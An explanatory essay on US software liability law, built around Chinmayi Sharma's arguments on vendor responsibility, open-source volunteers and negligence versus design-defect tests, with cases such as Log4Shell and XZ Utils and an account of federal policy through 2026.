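# Chinmayi Sharma on Liability for Software and AI Developers

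## Why software makers rarely pay for insecure code

Software liability is the legal responsibility of software makers and sellers for the harm that flaws in their software cause. It is limited in the United States. When a criminal gets into a hospital's records through a flaw in a program the hospital bought, or a botched update shuts down the hospital's computers, the company that made the program usually owes nothing. The hospital, its patients and its insurer bear the cost.

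Chinmayi Sharma, an associate professor at Fordham Law School, is one of the scholars who want software makers to pay for insecure code more often. She founded a technology company and built custom software before law school, according to her author page, Just Security's *Chinmayi Sharma*, and later worked at a telecommunications law firm in Washington. Her faculty profile, Georgetown Law's *Chinmayi Sharma*, lists her on the masthead of Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, and on Microsoft's Responsible AI Committee. It also lists her as an adviser to the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI. The institute is a private body whose summaries of the law US courts often follow.

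### A faulty wheel

A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue for compensation. A 1916 case illustrates the kinds of tort that matter here. Benjamin Cardozo, then a judge on New York's highest court, held the Buick Motor Company responsible for a faulty wheel that another firm had supplied. As Dempsey (2023) recounts in *Cybersecurity's Third Rail*, carmakers of the time usually argued that they sold to dealers, so the driver had no contract with them, and that they only assembled parts other people made. Cardozo rejected both defences. He wrote that a company that sells a finished car must run ordinary tests on the components, and that it owes more care when danger is more likely.

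Buick's fault was negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. To prove it, the driver has to show that Buick did less than a careful carmaker would have done. Under strict liability, the driver could win even if Buick had tested every spoke, because a careful seller is still liable when a defective wheel hurts someone. Products liability is the law that makes sellers liable for injuries from defective products, and *Product Liability Suits for FDA-Regulated AI/ML Software* says it covers both negligence and strict liability. The defect may be in a single wheel or in the design of all of them. The second kind is called a design defect, and an injured driver often proves it by pointing to a reasonable safer design, such as thicker spokes.

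A software vendor (a company that sells or licenses software) is in roughly the same position as Buick was. It builds its product partly from other people's code, and its customers cannot inspect the result. Dempsey, a lecturer at Berkeley's law school, draws this parallel. The comparison fails in one respect, because bad code mostly causes financial loss rather than the physical injuries that bad wheels cause.

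### What stops a lawsuit

The customer's first obstacle is the licence. Musser (2025) reports in *Software Torts and Software Contracts*, a law review note on developers' duties, that vendors routinely use it to disclaim implied warranties and tort liability or to limit what they will pay, and that courts routinely enforce those terms even in take-it-or-leave-it contracts. Makers of physical goods once used similar disclaimers. According to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work*, courts rejected those as strict liability spread, but did not reject software's. A customer can still sue over an express promise that the code is secure, though Musser remarks that "very few software vendors are so foolish" as to make one.

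People who never agreed to a licence still face the economic loss rule, which generally bars tort claims for purely financial harm. Suppose thieves copy patients' records out of the hospital's database. The patients have no contract with the database vendor, so no disclaimer binds them, but many courts will dismiss their claim because they suffered no bodily injury or property damage. Judges apply the rule to strangers because they fear that a moment's inattention could bankrupt a firm, and to customers because they think the two sides should have bargained over remedies in the contract. Sharkey, in *The Remains of the Citadel (Economic Loss Rule in Products Cases)*, traces the rule's full emergence in products cases to the mid-1960s, when strict products liability threatened to erase the line between tort and contract.

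For carmakers the rule still leaves plenty of liability, because cars injure people. Most freestanding software can cause only financial loss, so for its makers the same rule comes close to immunity. The fear behind it is a serious one all the same. Every customer runs the same code, and one flaw can hit all of them in an afternoon. By Musser's account, the faulty update that the security firm CrowdStrike sent out in July 2024 caused about $10 billion in losses, with no attacker involved. Nor is the rule uniform. In litigation over a data breach at the retailer Target, a federal court in 2014 reviewed the law of eleven states and concluded that in six of them the rule did not, on its face, bar the claims. (Target was the company that held the data, though, and had not written the software.)

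Suits over bad code have sometimes gone ahead when the code physically injured someone. Musser lists a heart monitor that malfunctioned and burned a patient's heart, a computer chip that made a truck stall in an open intersection, and a baby monitor whose alarm failed before a child died. The baby monitor case is weaker support than it appears, because the parents lost. Their expert evidence was inadequate for a claim about complex software, and the South Carolina court accepted only that a better-supported design defect claim would have been proper. In all three cases the code was inside a physical device, which made it easier for a court to treat the whole device as a product. Courts have often been unsure whether code on its own is a product or a service.

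The remaining obstacle is that nobody has settled what a careful software developer does. A negligence claim needs a standard of care, which is hard to define when every developer ships bugs, or errors that make software behave in unintended ways. A developer cannot test a program on every combination of machines and settings that customers will use. Some bugs are also vulnerabilities, which an attacker can exploit to steal, alter or block data or systems, and in those cases the defendant can also argue that a criminal did the damage. *Products Liability and the Internet of (Insecure) Things* lists that intervening crime among the reasons commentators have doubted such suits. Still, security standards may be more settled than vendors suggest. Musser cites a review of Federal Trade Commission settlements in which the agency seems to have insisted on a fairly consistent set of minimum security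 practices. However, those settlements punish companies without compensating anyone, and the agency's authority in this area remains in doubt.

These obstacles arise at different stages of a case. Disclaimers and the economic loss rule concern whether the vendor owed the victim any duty. A judge ordinarily decides that as a matter of law, often before anyone looks at the code. The standard of care matters only once a duty is established. Even a perfect definition of careful programming would therefore do little by itself for most victims, yet Musser observes that reformers have spent far more effort on that definition than on the scope of the duty.

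### The 2023 strategy

Legal commentators had called for reform for decades before the federal government showed much interest. In March 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had created to plan the country's cyber defences, recommended a law making the final assemblers of software and hardware liable when attackers exploit known vulnerabilities that remain unpatched. The Biden administration went further in its *National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023), saying that markets often reward companies for selling vulnerable products and promising to work with Congress on "legislation establishing liability for software products and services."

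The administration also set out what such a law should contain. Vendors with market power could no longer disclaim all liability. Software in specific high-risk settings would have to meet higher standards of care. A safe harbor would shield companies from liability if they followed specified practices for developing and maintaining their products securely. Its terms would draw on the Secure Software Development Framework, a set of recommended practices from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and would change as tools improved. The White House wanted to hold responsible whoever could best prevent the harm. It ruled out end users. It also spared developers of open-source software, which anyone can use and change free of charge, when a company builds their component into a commercial product. The Log4Shell flaw of 2021 was in such a component.

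The proposal was more modest than the alarm it caused suggested. A small vendor could have kept its disclaimer unchanged. A large one could presumably still have capped its damages, since the White House objected only to "fully disclaiming" liability. The strategy's liability section also does not mention the economic loss rule, and a statute that kept the rule intact would have done little for the hospital's patients. Dempsey understood the aim as reasonable rather than perfect security, and the drafters used the negligence terms "reasonable precautions" and "duty of care". Sharma joined the debate on that point in October 2023, when she and Benjamin Zipursky, a torts scholar at Fordham, argued in a Lawfare reply that products liability would be a better foundation than negligence, according to the Strauss Center's *Sharma Discusses Cybersecurity Liability Issues* (2023).

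Liability was meant to work alongside secure by design, the policy that a product's maker should build security in from the start. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that promotes it, defines it as building technology so that it reasonably protects against attackers getting into devices, data and connected infrastructure. CISA could publish principles but could not make vendors follow them, and the White House argued that disclaimers weakened whatever incentive vendors had. Eugenia Lostri, then Lawfare's fellow in technology policy, said in a podcast, Pell, Lostri and colleagues' *Eugenia Lostri and Justin Sherman on Security by Design in Practice* (2024), that a company that adopted the principles would earn at least a presumption against liability. The threat of lawsuits would therefore push companies to adopt the principles and gain this safe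 harbor.

That only works if people agree on what secure by design means. Lostri and Justin Sherman, who runs a research firm, examined whether they do for Lawfare's Security by Design project, a series begun in 2023 on how law should demand secure software and when liability should follow. They interviewed experts at Google, Microsoft, CISA, CrowdStrike and elsewhere; Apple declined. The experts agreed at a high level. Several companies, for instance, said they steer programmers to approved languages that rule out common memory errors and require formal approval for anything else. But the interviewees were mostly from large firms that already had security processes, and they agreed on a way of working. A court would need a more definite standard to decide whether a particular vendor had done enough.

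The project ended in September 2025 after two years and more than two dozen pieces. Its closing paper, Ghaffari-Tabrizi, Sherman and Rosenzweig's *Security by Design in Perspective* (2025), still lists metrics as a challenge and the best mix of incentives as an open question. Google helps fund Lawfare, which discloses the support, and the paper's lead author works on federal policy at Google. These ties are relevant because the paper is about vendor liability and leaves the liability model open.

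### What became of the proposal

As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed any statute of the kind the White House described. The Biden administration relied instead on the government's purchasing power, requiring companies that sold software to federal agencies to attest that they followed secure development practices. A false attestation could expose a company to a government suit under the False Claims Act. In January 2025, days before leaving office, President Biden ordered vendors to supply evidence as well.

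A month later, in *The MAGA Case for Software Liability*, Dempsey (2025) tried to persuade the new administration to keep pursuing software liability by appealing to its own priorities. Chinese hackers had listened in on American phone calls, apparently without using a backdoor in Chinese equipment, while Washington was on track to spend $5 billion replacing such equipment. Dempsey also argued that flawed software wasted public money, since the government is a major buyer, and that dominant firms were failing to innovate. As evidence, Dempsey noted that 21 of the 25 weaknesses on a widely used 2024 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses had also been on the 2023 list.

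Dempsey's strongest evidence is on innovation, because it bears on what a careful developer could have done. Google put 1.5 million lines of Rust, a language that prevents memory errors, into the 2022 version of Android and had no memory-safety flaws in that code. Dempsey concedes that rewriting the vast amount of older code is impractical, and he would accept partial fixes for it. He dislikes the attestation scheme, which asked for encryption "to the extent practicable" and "a good-faith effort" on sourcing code. He wants vendors to vouch for the product itself (no default passwords, no known exploited vulnerabilities) and to be liable to the government if it still has a flaw they could readily have avoided. He proposes doing this through procurement rather than waiting for Congress.

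The administration closed that route in two steps. On 6 June 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025), that struck out parts of Biden's January order. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) explains that these included the plan to write the attestations into federal procurement rules. The order kept NIST working on its guidance for secure development. Then, in January 2026, the White House budget director withdrew the attestation requirement itself. His memo, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026), called the requirement "unproven and burdensome" and left each agency to decide whether to use the form.

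A new national strategy followed on 6 March 2026. It has about three pages of substance, compared with roughly 34 in the 2023 strategy, and does not discuss new regulation or greater liability for US companies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"* (2026). The White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026) does pledge to "address liability", but the pledge appears in a sentence about reducing compliance burdens and could as easily mean shielding vendors from liability as exposing them to it. The promised action plan might have settled the question, but it did not come out with the strategy, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026).

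Recent proposals in Congress to widen liability have focused on AI. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents, as Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. A House Democrat has floated a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue the developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Another Senate proposal, the Telecommunications Cybersecurity and Resilience Act, would instead limit the liability of major technology firms, according to Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group. Butler attacked the proposal in November 2026 in EPIC's *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber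 Liability and State Enforcement*, after AI systems had sharply increased the number of vulnerabilities found over the previous six months.

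## Deciding who should pay: vendors and open-source developers

A law that makes software companies pay for insecure code must specify which ones, because a single program usually contains code from many developers. A hospital's billing system might come from a vendor that wrote a fifth of the code and took the rest from open-source projects. The 2023 strategy placed liability on the vendor. Sharma had argued for the same choice seven months earlier in the Lawfare article *Open-Source Security* (2022).

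Sharma starts from the idea that open-source code is shared infrastructure and, like a road, deteriorates if nobody looks after it. This happens because its maintainers run short of time, not because copying wears the code out. Maintainers are the developers who read bug reports, check changes that strangers propose and write patches to fix flaws. A company that builds a product on the code saves the same money whether or not it helps with this work, so most companies leave it to others.

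Those companies also have little incentive to check the code they take. DFRLab's *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* (2024) notes that buyers can rarely judge a program's security. Sharma thinks vendors have even less incentive to secure borrowed code than their own. The vendor owns no intellectual property in it, customers do not associate it with the vendor's brand, and no contract requires a supplier to warn the vendor when someone finds a flaw, so the vendor has to look for flaws itself.

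Sharma concludes that vendors are the least-cost avoiders, meaning they can prevent the harm most cheaply, and that the law should make them, rather than volunteers or end users, pay when they fail to prevent it.

### From Log4j to the customer

Log4j is a free component that programs written in Java use to record errors, and volunteers at the Apache Software Foundation maintain it. The flaw later named Log4Shell entered the code in 2013. In *Tragedy of the Digital Commons*, a longer law review version of the argument, Sharma (2023) cites the Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel that examined the episode. The board concluded that a focused review by someone with security experience could have caught the flaw in 2013, but that the volunteers lacked the resources for one.

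Vendors spent the next eight years building Log4j into their products. Scanning would not have found the flaw, because a scan of this kind checks components against a list of known flaws, and nobody had reported this one until a Chinese security researcher raised the alarm on 9 December 2021. The volunteers fixed it quickly. Every vendor then had to find Log4j in its products, where it often sat several components deep, decide whether the flaw affected them, and send customers an update, which the customers had to install.

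Nearly two weeks after the alarm, 30 percent of organisations had not begun to look for the vulnerable Log4j code in their systems. Over the following year, at least a quarter of new Log4j downloads were the old, vulnerable version, a mistake that a scan during development would have caught. Iranian hackers broke into a US federal agency through an unpatched copy as early as February 2022, and the agency found out in April, when CISA scanned its systems.

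This sequence supports part of Sharma's case. A vendor that built in the vulnerable version in mid-2022, or delayed the patch, could have prevented the harm with little effort, but a vendor exposed in the first days of December 2021 could not have. Vendor liability also does little for a customer that leaves a patch uninstalled, as the federal agency did. It is hard to say how much damage came in those first days. Sharma writes that, by some estimates, nearly half the world's corporate networks suffered a successful exploit within five days, but the headline of the news story she cites refers to networks that attackers had targeted.

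In a simpler case, the credit bureau Equifax ignored a patch for an open-source flaw and lost the personal information of nearly 150 million Americans through that flaw. Extra maintainers would not have helped, because the patch already existed. But the case fits vendor liability awkwardly, because Equifax was running the software and had not sold it to the people whose records it lost.

Sharma uses Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in a library that encrypts web traffic, as an example of what can happen when software has too few maintainers. Two full-time developers were responsible for more than 500,000 lines of code, though she later described them as unpaid volunteers, so the details are a little uncertain. The open-source community issued a patch the day the flaw became public, but more than 41,000 devices were still vulnerable in July 2022.

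### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

The vendor chooses what goes into the product, so only it can check a component before customers depend on it. Sharma cites an estimate that dealing with a bad component while writing the software costs about one percent as much as replacing it after release. The estimate comes from a guide by Microsoft and WhiteSource, a company that sells tools for this kind of checking. An end user, such as the cupcake shop in Sharma's example, cannot examine its software at all. The volunteer who wrote the component could examine it, but usually doesn't know who is using it or for what.

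She also expects volunteers to quit if the law burdens them. The Python Package Index, a public registry of code, told maintainers of its most-downloaded 1 percent of projects to protect their accounts with two-factor authentication. Authors of some extremely popular projects threatened to leave. Sharma infers that open source cannot raise its own standards unaided. Post Status doubted that in *When the free rider is government*, and the example is a poor fit, since an open-source registry imposed the rule. It does show that even a small demand can upset volunteers, and a lawsuit would be a much greater burden than two-factor authentication.

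Sharma gives three reasons for making vendors pay without distinguishing between them: vendors can act at the lowest cost, they are most at fault, and they earn the most from the code. When a patch exists, all three reasons apply to the vendor. When nobody yet knows about the flaw, the first does not, because acting at the library costs least, even if the volunteers there should not have to pay. One expert review of Log4j in 2013 might have protected everyone, whereas thousands of vendors reviewing it separately would have repeated the same work.

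Making vendors liable might still fund such reviews indirectly. In a 2022 interview on the Tech Refactored podcast (*Open Source Software*), Sharma said that a diligent vendor would report flaws to the maintainer and warn other users, so small firms would benefit from checks they could not afford.

John Speed Meyers is less sure. He heads a research group at Chainguard, which sells hardened open-source software. In Lostri, Meyers and colleagues' Lawfare podcast *Securing Open Source Software, with John Speed Meyers & Paul Gibert* (2024), he agreed that liable companies would have reason to invest in the code they use, but he suspected that they might retreat to a "walled garden" of well-kept projects and stop using the rest. In 2022, Google was already selling something close to that, a service offering vetted copies of open-source projects. Such an arrangement might suit vendors' customers,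 but it would do little for the maintainers of projects left out.

### Why a list of components is not enough

Months before Log4Shell, a 2021 executive order had required companies selling to federal agencies to supply a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a product. Sharma thinks these lists are useful. An agency that hears of a flawed component can use them to look up which of its software contains that component. Without them, large companies took weeks just to find where they were exposed to Log4Shell, and by one employee's account Google had more than 500 engineers going through code.

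However, the list does not show the agency which components are dangerous, and it sets no minimum standard for the vendor. As of 2022, it had no mandatory format either. A customer had to decipher the list, compare each component with a public catalogue such as the National Vulnerability Database, and keep checking as new flaws appeared. Sharma thought Google and Intel could manage this but many small businesses could not. The customer therefore still has to judge the risk, and she argues that the customer is badly placed to do so.

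CISA recommended a companion document in which the vendor states whether a known flaw affects its product, but vendors didn't have to follow the recommendation. The order covered only federal contractors. Sharma told Tech Refactored that she hadn't heard of anything extending it to software the government had already bought.

### What the 2022 figures count

Sharma's Lawfare article says that 97 percent of software contains open source, and the abstract of the law review article says more than 97 percent of "all software" does. According to the body of the law review article, the figure comes from 2,409 codebases in seventeen industries, which the software testing company Synopsys analysed for a report in April 2022. These were audited codebases, which may not be typical of all software. The claim that 78 percent of code is open source also describes only the code in that study.

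Bryan Choi, a law professor at the University of Colorado, cites the company's 2024 report in *Tainted Source Code* (2025). According to the report, 96 percent of 1,067 audited codebases contained open source, so Sharma's point that open source is nearly everywhere clearly still holds after this correction. The report also found high-risk vulnerabilities in 74 percent of the codebases, up from 48 percent in 2022.

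Her figure for unpatched devices needs more correction. The Lawfare article says 60 percent of nearly 3 billion affected devices were still unpatched after seven months. But the security firm Rezilion published the 60 percent figure in April 2022, about four months after the alarm, so it cannot describe the situation at seven months. In the law review article, Sharma applies the same percentage to "hundreds of millions" of devices, far fewer than 3 billion.

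Sharma's claim that about 30 percent of open-source projects have a single maintainer seems to come from a 2022 presentation by Eric Brewer of Google. Synopsys counted 23 percent.

### Remedies beyond liability

The law review article develops the road comparison into an economic argument. Its title alludes to a common pasture that herders ruin because each of them gains by grazing more animals. In open source, the shared resource is maintainers' time. Sharma separates "Contributing Consumers" such as Google, where a tenth of developers work on open-source projects, from "Irresponsible Consumers", which profit from the code without maintaining or checking it. Every company would be better off if all of them shared the cost, but a company that pays while the others hold back may get little for its money. The worst harm also falls on outsiders, since a breach that costs a vendor money can endanger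 people who rely on a water system. Because nobody has a full record of who uses which code, even a willing donor cannot tell which projects most need help.

Sharma concedes that making irresponsible companies pay "would probably be insufficient and hard to implement" on its own. She would have the government designate open source as critical infrastructure, a status that energy and healthcare already have, so that its developers could get grants and take part in federal planning. In the Tech Refactored interview, she admitted that designation by itself changes little. She pressed hardest there for a census of the open-source code inside critical systems, with federal funding and firm deadlines. Liability can't replace the census, because even if every vendor became careful, old systems would still contain components whose maintainers have died or moved on, and nobody knows where they all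 are.

The work also needs money. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry-backed group, estimated that its plan would cost $147.9 million over two years, and companies including Microsoft and Google had pledged $30 million. Sharma suggests that federal agencies could contribute grants and security reviews. She doubts that free tools will help much while their use is optional. One such tool, in-toto, was developed partly with government money and had been available since 2016. Its developers believe it could have prevented at least 83 percent of thirty major supply-chain attacks, and she says it could have stopped the SolarWinds hack if anyone had used it there.

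So she concludes by calling for mandatory security standards for companies that profit from open source, perhaps only the largest ones or those whose software supports critical functions. To limit lawsuits, she points to the Solarium Commission's proposed safe harbor, which would protect companies that comply in good faith from liability for attacks by hostile states, terrorist groups or designated criminal gangs. This protection is broad. State hackers were among those who exploited Log4Shell, so a compliant vendor would often owe the victims nothing, and the law's value would depend on the quality of its standards.

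### Whether to exempt volunteers

Sharma uses an analogy to argue that open-source developers should not be liable. If she picked strawberries by the roadside, baked them into a shortcake and sold it at a farmers' market, she, not the grower, would be to blame for any food poisoning. Legal scholars have mostly agreed. Choi reports that DFRLab reviewed the literature in 2024 and found no article that endorsed including open-source developers in a liability regime.

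Meyers and Paul Gibert, a colleague at Chainguard, questioned that consensus in a Lawfare article in April 2024. When they discussed the article on Lostri and colleagues' podcast, they worried about malicious code. Open-source licences offer code "as is", with no promise that it is safe. Meyers asked whether someone who deliberately publishes a harmful package should escape responsibility by attaching such a licence. He thought the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, might already cover this, but he knew of no case that addressed the question.

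A near miss that spring shows what they had in mind. As Choi recounts, a contributor using the name Jia Tan spent about two years winning the trust of the lone volunteer who maintained XZ Utils, a compression tool installed on hundreds of millions of computers. Other pseudonymous accounts pressed the volunteer to hand over control. In January 2023, Jia Tan gained the power to change the code, and in February 2024 added a hidden backdoor. Another developer noticed it by chance before it spread widely.

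Sharma's position can accommodate this. She exempts volunteers because they give away something useful and make no money from it, so her reasoning does not protect a saboteur, whose contribution is not useful. She and Meyers both complain that companies can keep shipping insecure components without facing consequences. The remaining gap matters less in practice than in principle, since whoever was behind Jia Tan is unlikely to pay damages in an American court.

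The disagreement with Choi is deeper. Choi would extend tort liability to careless donors of code as well as malicious ones, and considers it impractical to make vendors alone inspect everything they use. Choi's model is the law on donated food and blood. The common law gives donors of tainted food no special treatment, and legislatures have added only limited safe harbors. This comparison exposes a weakness in the strawberry analogy, because the grower never offered anyone the berries, while an open-source developer publishes code for others to use.

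Even so, Sharma has the stronger argument where the donor is a lone volunteer. Choi cites one count in which about 7 million of 11.8 million open-source projects have a single maintainer. A judgment against such a person would compensate almost nobody, and the threat of one could drive maintainers away from projects that vendors depend on.

That reasoning does not obviously extend to Google, whose paid staff also write open-source code. The European Union exempts open-source software only when people develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. Sharma pointed to that exemption in the draft Cyber Resilience Act, and Choi notes a similar one in the EU's 2024 directive on product liability. An American legislator could adopt the same exemption but would need to exclude sabotage from it, because a hacker who gives away a malicious package may not be engaged in commerce either.

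## Choosing the legal test: negligence or product defect

Making vendors responsible does not settle what a customer has to prove against them. Sharma co-wrote two articles on this in 2023 and appeared to reach different answers. In July, she and John Speed Meyers, the Chainguard researcher, favoured negligence in Just Security's *Bugs in the Software Liability Debate*. In October, she and Zipursky preferred products liability in the Lawfare article *Who's Afraid of Products Liability?*

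### The case for negligence

Sharma and Meyers began by rejecting the common argument that software developers should not be strictly liable for flaws because nobody can write perfect code. Carmakers are strictly liable, they pointed out, even though nobody can build a perfect car. In their view, strict liability makes sense when the maker can prevent the harm most cheaply and society gains by moving the whole cost onto the maker.

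They accepted that software companies are better placed than users to prevent bugs, but doubted that society would gain from making every developer pay for every bug. A few rich companies make cars, largely from standard parts, while countless developers, many with little money, make software of every kind. Strict liability might suit a company that makes medical devices, but imposing it on all developers would be "heavy handed, to say the least." A single bug could put a talented new video game developer out of business.

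Under negligence, a court can treat the device company and the game developer differently. Depending on the product and its users, a developer might only have to warn people about a known risk, or might have to search for risks that nobody has reported.

To apply a negligence test, a court needs to know what reasonable care is, and Sharma and Meyers thought there was little evidence about which security measures reduce harm. Randomised trials, common in medicine, are rare in software security, and some contracts restrict researchers from benchmarking security tools. Industry can fill this gap with its own evidence. Companies that sell security tools can lobby for a standard that requires those tools, and large vendors can support expensive requirements that smaller rivals cannot meet. Companies sued by customers over data breaches already pay experts to tell the court what good security looks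 like. Sharma and Meyers wanted foundations and the government to fund independent research, which would help but take years.

### Why "no known vulnerabilities" is a poor standard

Some commentators propose a simpler standard, that vendors should ship no software with known vulnerabilities. Anyone can check compliance against public lists, which held more than 200,000 vulnerabilities by April 2023. One analysis that Sharma and Meyers cite in the Just Security article found known vulnerabilities in over 80 percent of commercial codebases.

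They thought the rule could make security worse, because a developer can comply by not looking for flaws. Researchers tend to find flaws in popular components, so a vendor could replace a popular component with an obscure one that nobody has examined, and its product would comply.

Requiring vendors to examine borrowed code as closely as their own would close that loophole, but Sharma and Meyers called the idea "preposterous." They gave the example of a recent 1,000-line program that stored data about vulnerabilities and used pandas, an open-source library of more than 1,000,000 lines. The developer would have had to review all of pandas as well.

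This is in some tension with Sharma's 2022 argument that vendors should pay for failing to secure borrowed code. The two positions are compatible if vendors only have to scan for reported flaws and install patches, which costs little even for a library the size of pandas. They are harder to reconcile when nobody has reported the flaw. Sharma and Meyers noted that if a component's developer misses an easy flaw, every project that uses the component must later fix it, often at greater cost than the developer would have faced. The component's developer is then the least-cost avoider, so Sharma cannot defend her exemption for volunteers on cost alone.

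### The design-defect test

Sharma and Zipursky's October proposal relies mainly on the law of design defects. Under their test, as quoted in Bambauer and Teplinsky's *Standards of Care and Safe Harbors in Software Liability* (2024), a court asks whether the maker could and should have chosen a different design "in light of knowable risks and feasible alternatives." Courts in some states decide this by weighing the cost of a safer design against the harm it would have prevented.

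The product defect test depends mainly on whether the product was safe, and only secondarily on the vendor's efforts. Sharma and Zipursky thought this suited software because a vendor can follow every published security framework and still sell something unsafe. As Musser quotes them, negligence might excuse a vendor that "technically crossed the t's and dotted the i's", whereas "products liability would demand more." They also expected the test to make companies invest in addressing risks that are "unknown but reasonably discoverable", which a rule about known vulnerabilities does not do. According to the Strauss Center, they also claimed that products liability helps bridge the gap between what the industry knows and what a court knows.

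Current legal obstacles would make the test of little use, so Sharma and Zipursky wanted Congress to declare software a product, make liability waivers unenforceable and relax the economic loss rule. States disagree about whether software is a product. Lubin (2024) surveyed all fifty in *On Software Bugs and Legal Bugs* and found that some limit products to tangible things, some define them more broadly and others do not define them. Musser complains that Sharma and Zipursky did not say how far Congress should relax the economic loss rule.

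The test is also expensive to apply. Bambauer and Teplinsky point out that both sides must reconstruct, years later, which alternative designs were available and what each would have cost.

### Whether the two articles conflict

Sharma's positions, taken three months apart, do not necessarily conflict, because products liability often does not mean strict liability for design defects. Turner and Richardson (1999), in *Software Defect Classes and No-fault Liability*, explain that the American Law Institute's restatement of products liability bases the standard for design defects on negligence and keeps strict liability for manufacturing defects, such as a single badly made wheel. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* likewise describes the institute's 1998 approach to design as closer to negligence than to strict liability. Sharma and Meyers had noted in July that products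 liability can use either standard.

The October article is therefore better understood as a response to a problem that the July article left open. Sharma worried in July that industry would write the standard of care, and the test she chose in October does not make meeting an industry standard a complete defence. The test also makes her worry about evidence less serious, because a customer has to prove only that one alternative would have prevented one harm, which is much easier than showing that a practice improves security in general.

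Still, her emphasis changed. In July, she thought a developer's limited resources were a reason for leniency. A court that looks mainly at the product is less able to be lenient for that reason.

### An invented example

A made-up case shows how much the choice of test matters. A vendor sells billing software to hospitals and scans its components for reported flaws before release, but never afterwards. Rescanning would cost $200,000 a year and remove a 2 percent yearly chance of an attack that would cost the hospitals $30 million. The expected loss is therefore $600,000 a year, three times the cost of rescanning. Hackers later get in through a flaw that a rescan would have caught.

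Under current law, the vendor's disclaimer and the economic loss rule would probably defeat the hospitals' claim. By not rescanning, the vendor saves $200,000 a year and risks little except its reputation. A rule against shipping known vulnerabilities might not help the hospitals either, if the flaw became public only after the release.

In a negligence case, the hospitals would have a strong argument that a reasonable vendor spends $200,000 to prevent $600,000 of expected harm. The vendor could answer that its competitors do not rescan and that no security framework called for it. A court could reject this answer but would probably consider it as evidence of what reasonable vendors do.

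In a design-defect case, the hospitals would point to a safer design, which is the same program with the flawed component replaced. The court would again compare $200,000 with $600,000, but competitors' practices would matter less. The hospitals would probably win under either test, but their chances would be better under the design-defect test.

Under strict liability, the hospitals would win without the comparison, and the vendor would have to pay even if it had rescanned and the hackers had found another way in. If rescanning cost $800,000 instead, neither negligence nor the design-defect test would require it, so the hospitals would bear the loss. A strictly liable vendor would not rescan either, because paying for the occasional attack would be cheaper on average, but it would have to compensate the hospitals.

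The example also shows that the design-defect test is less of a threat to the game developer from the July article than it might seem. If the worst attack on a game would cost its players $1 million, a 2 percent chance of that attack is an expected loss of $20,000, so the test would not require a $200,000 precaution. But the developer is protected only because the stakes are low, and a developer with little money would lose that protection if it made something dangerous.

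### Dempsey's minimum rules

In a podcast interview, Pell and Dempsey's *Jim Dempsey on Standards for Software Liability* (2024), Dempsey called Sharma and Zipursky's article "wonderful" but thought their test still depended on what is reasonable. A jury may say only whether a product was unreasonably dangerous and how much the defendant owes, so other developers learn little about what to build. Dempsey recalled that courts spent decades working out car safety case by case before there were federal standards, and he thought that was too long to wait for cybersecurity.

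In *Standards for Software Liability*, Dempsey therefore proposed starting with a list of flaws that developers already know how to avoid, such as default passwords. A vendor whose product had one of these flaws would be almost automatically liable for the resulting harm. In the interview, he imagined a list of two dozen to perhaps a hundred items, and compared it to the rule that a lawnmower's blade must stop within three seconds. For any other flaw, the customer would have to prove a design defect. A vendor that had followed sound development practices would have a safe harbor from claims over hard-to-detect flaws.

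The hypothetical vendor would probably not qualify for a well-drafted safe harbor, since it never rescanned. But a safe harbor restores some of the protection for compliance that Sharma and Zipursky wanted to remove. Bambauer and Teplinsky warn that vendors may do no more than the safe harbor requires, and that large companies may lobby for costly requirements that keep out smaller rivals without improving security. Sharma and Meyers feared similar lobbying over the negligence standard.

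### Lipner's case against lawsuits

In *Incentives for Improving Software Security*, Lipner (2024) opposes tort liability altogether. Lipner created Microsoft's secure development process and runs SAFECode, an industry nonprofit, so he knows the engineering well but also has ties to the companies that customers would sue.

Lipner objects to Dempsey's list because vendors can reliably avoid only some of the flaws that matter. Banning default passwords is easy. But memory errors, which account for about 70 percent of reported vulnerabilities in major products, come from many kinds of small coding mistakes, and even the best tools miss some of these and raise false alarms. A list that vendors could reliably follow would therefore leave out much of the danger. Lipner also doubts that anyone could write a detailed safe harbor that lasts. A 2011 Microsoft guide that Dempsey admired includes 32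 errors that programmers must fix, but these are errors that one 2008 tool reports for programs in two languages, so the list is of little use to a vendor with different tools.

Lipner predicts an "avalanche" of lawsuits in which customers treat any remaining flaw as proof that the vendor fell short. Vendors would spend money on lawyers that they could have spent on security. He would rather have vendors attest to their practices and have the government audit vendors with suspicious records. He would also make every vendor publish a detailed account of how it develops software, so that customers and independent researchers could compare vendors.

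In the invented case, a reader of such an account might have noticed the missing rescans before the attack, which is an advantage over a lawsuit. But the hospitals would receive no compensation. Lipner's plan also built on the federal attestation requirement, which the White House withdrew in January 2026, so the plan now needs new political support, as liability does.

### Musser's objections

Musser thinks most reformers have drawn the boundary of liability in the wrong place. In the NotPetya attack of 2017, hackers working for Russia hid malicious code in accounting software made by a Ukrainian company, Linkos Group. The losses were about as large as those from CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024. Musser argues that Linkos could hardly have stopped a state-backed attack, whereas CrowdStrike cut corners, apparently by not testing its update adequately. Yet a law that covers only vulnerabilities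 would expose a company like Linkos to lawsuits and spare CrowdStrike, because no hacker exploited its bug.

Such a law could also encourage vendors to rush out security patches that break their customers' computers. Intel once fixed a vulnerability in some of its processors with a patch that slowed them by up to half.

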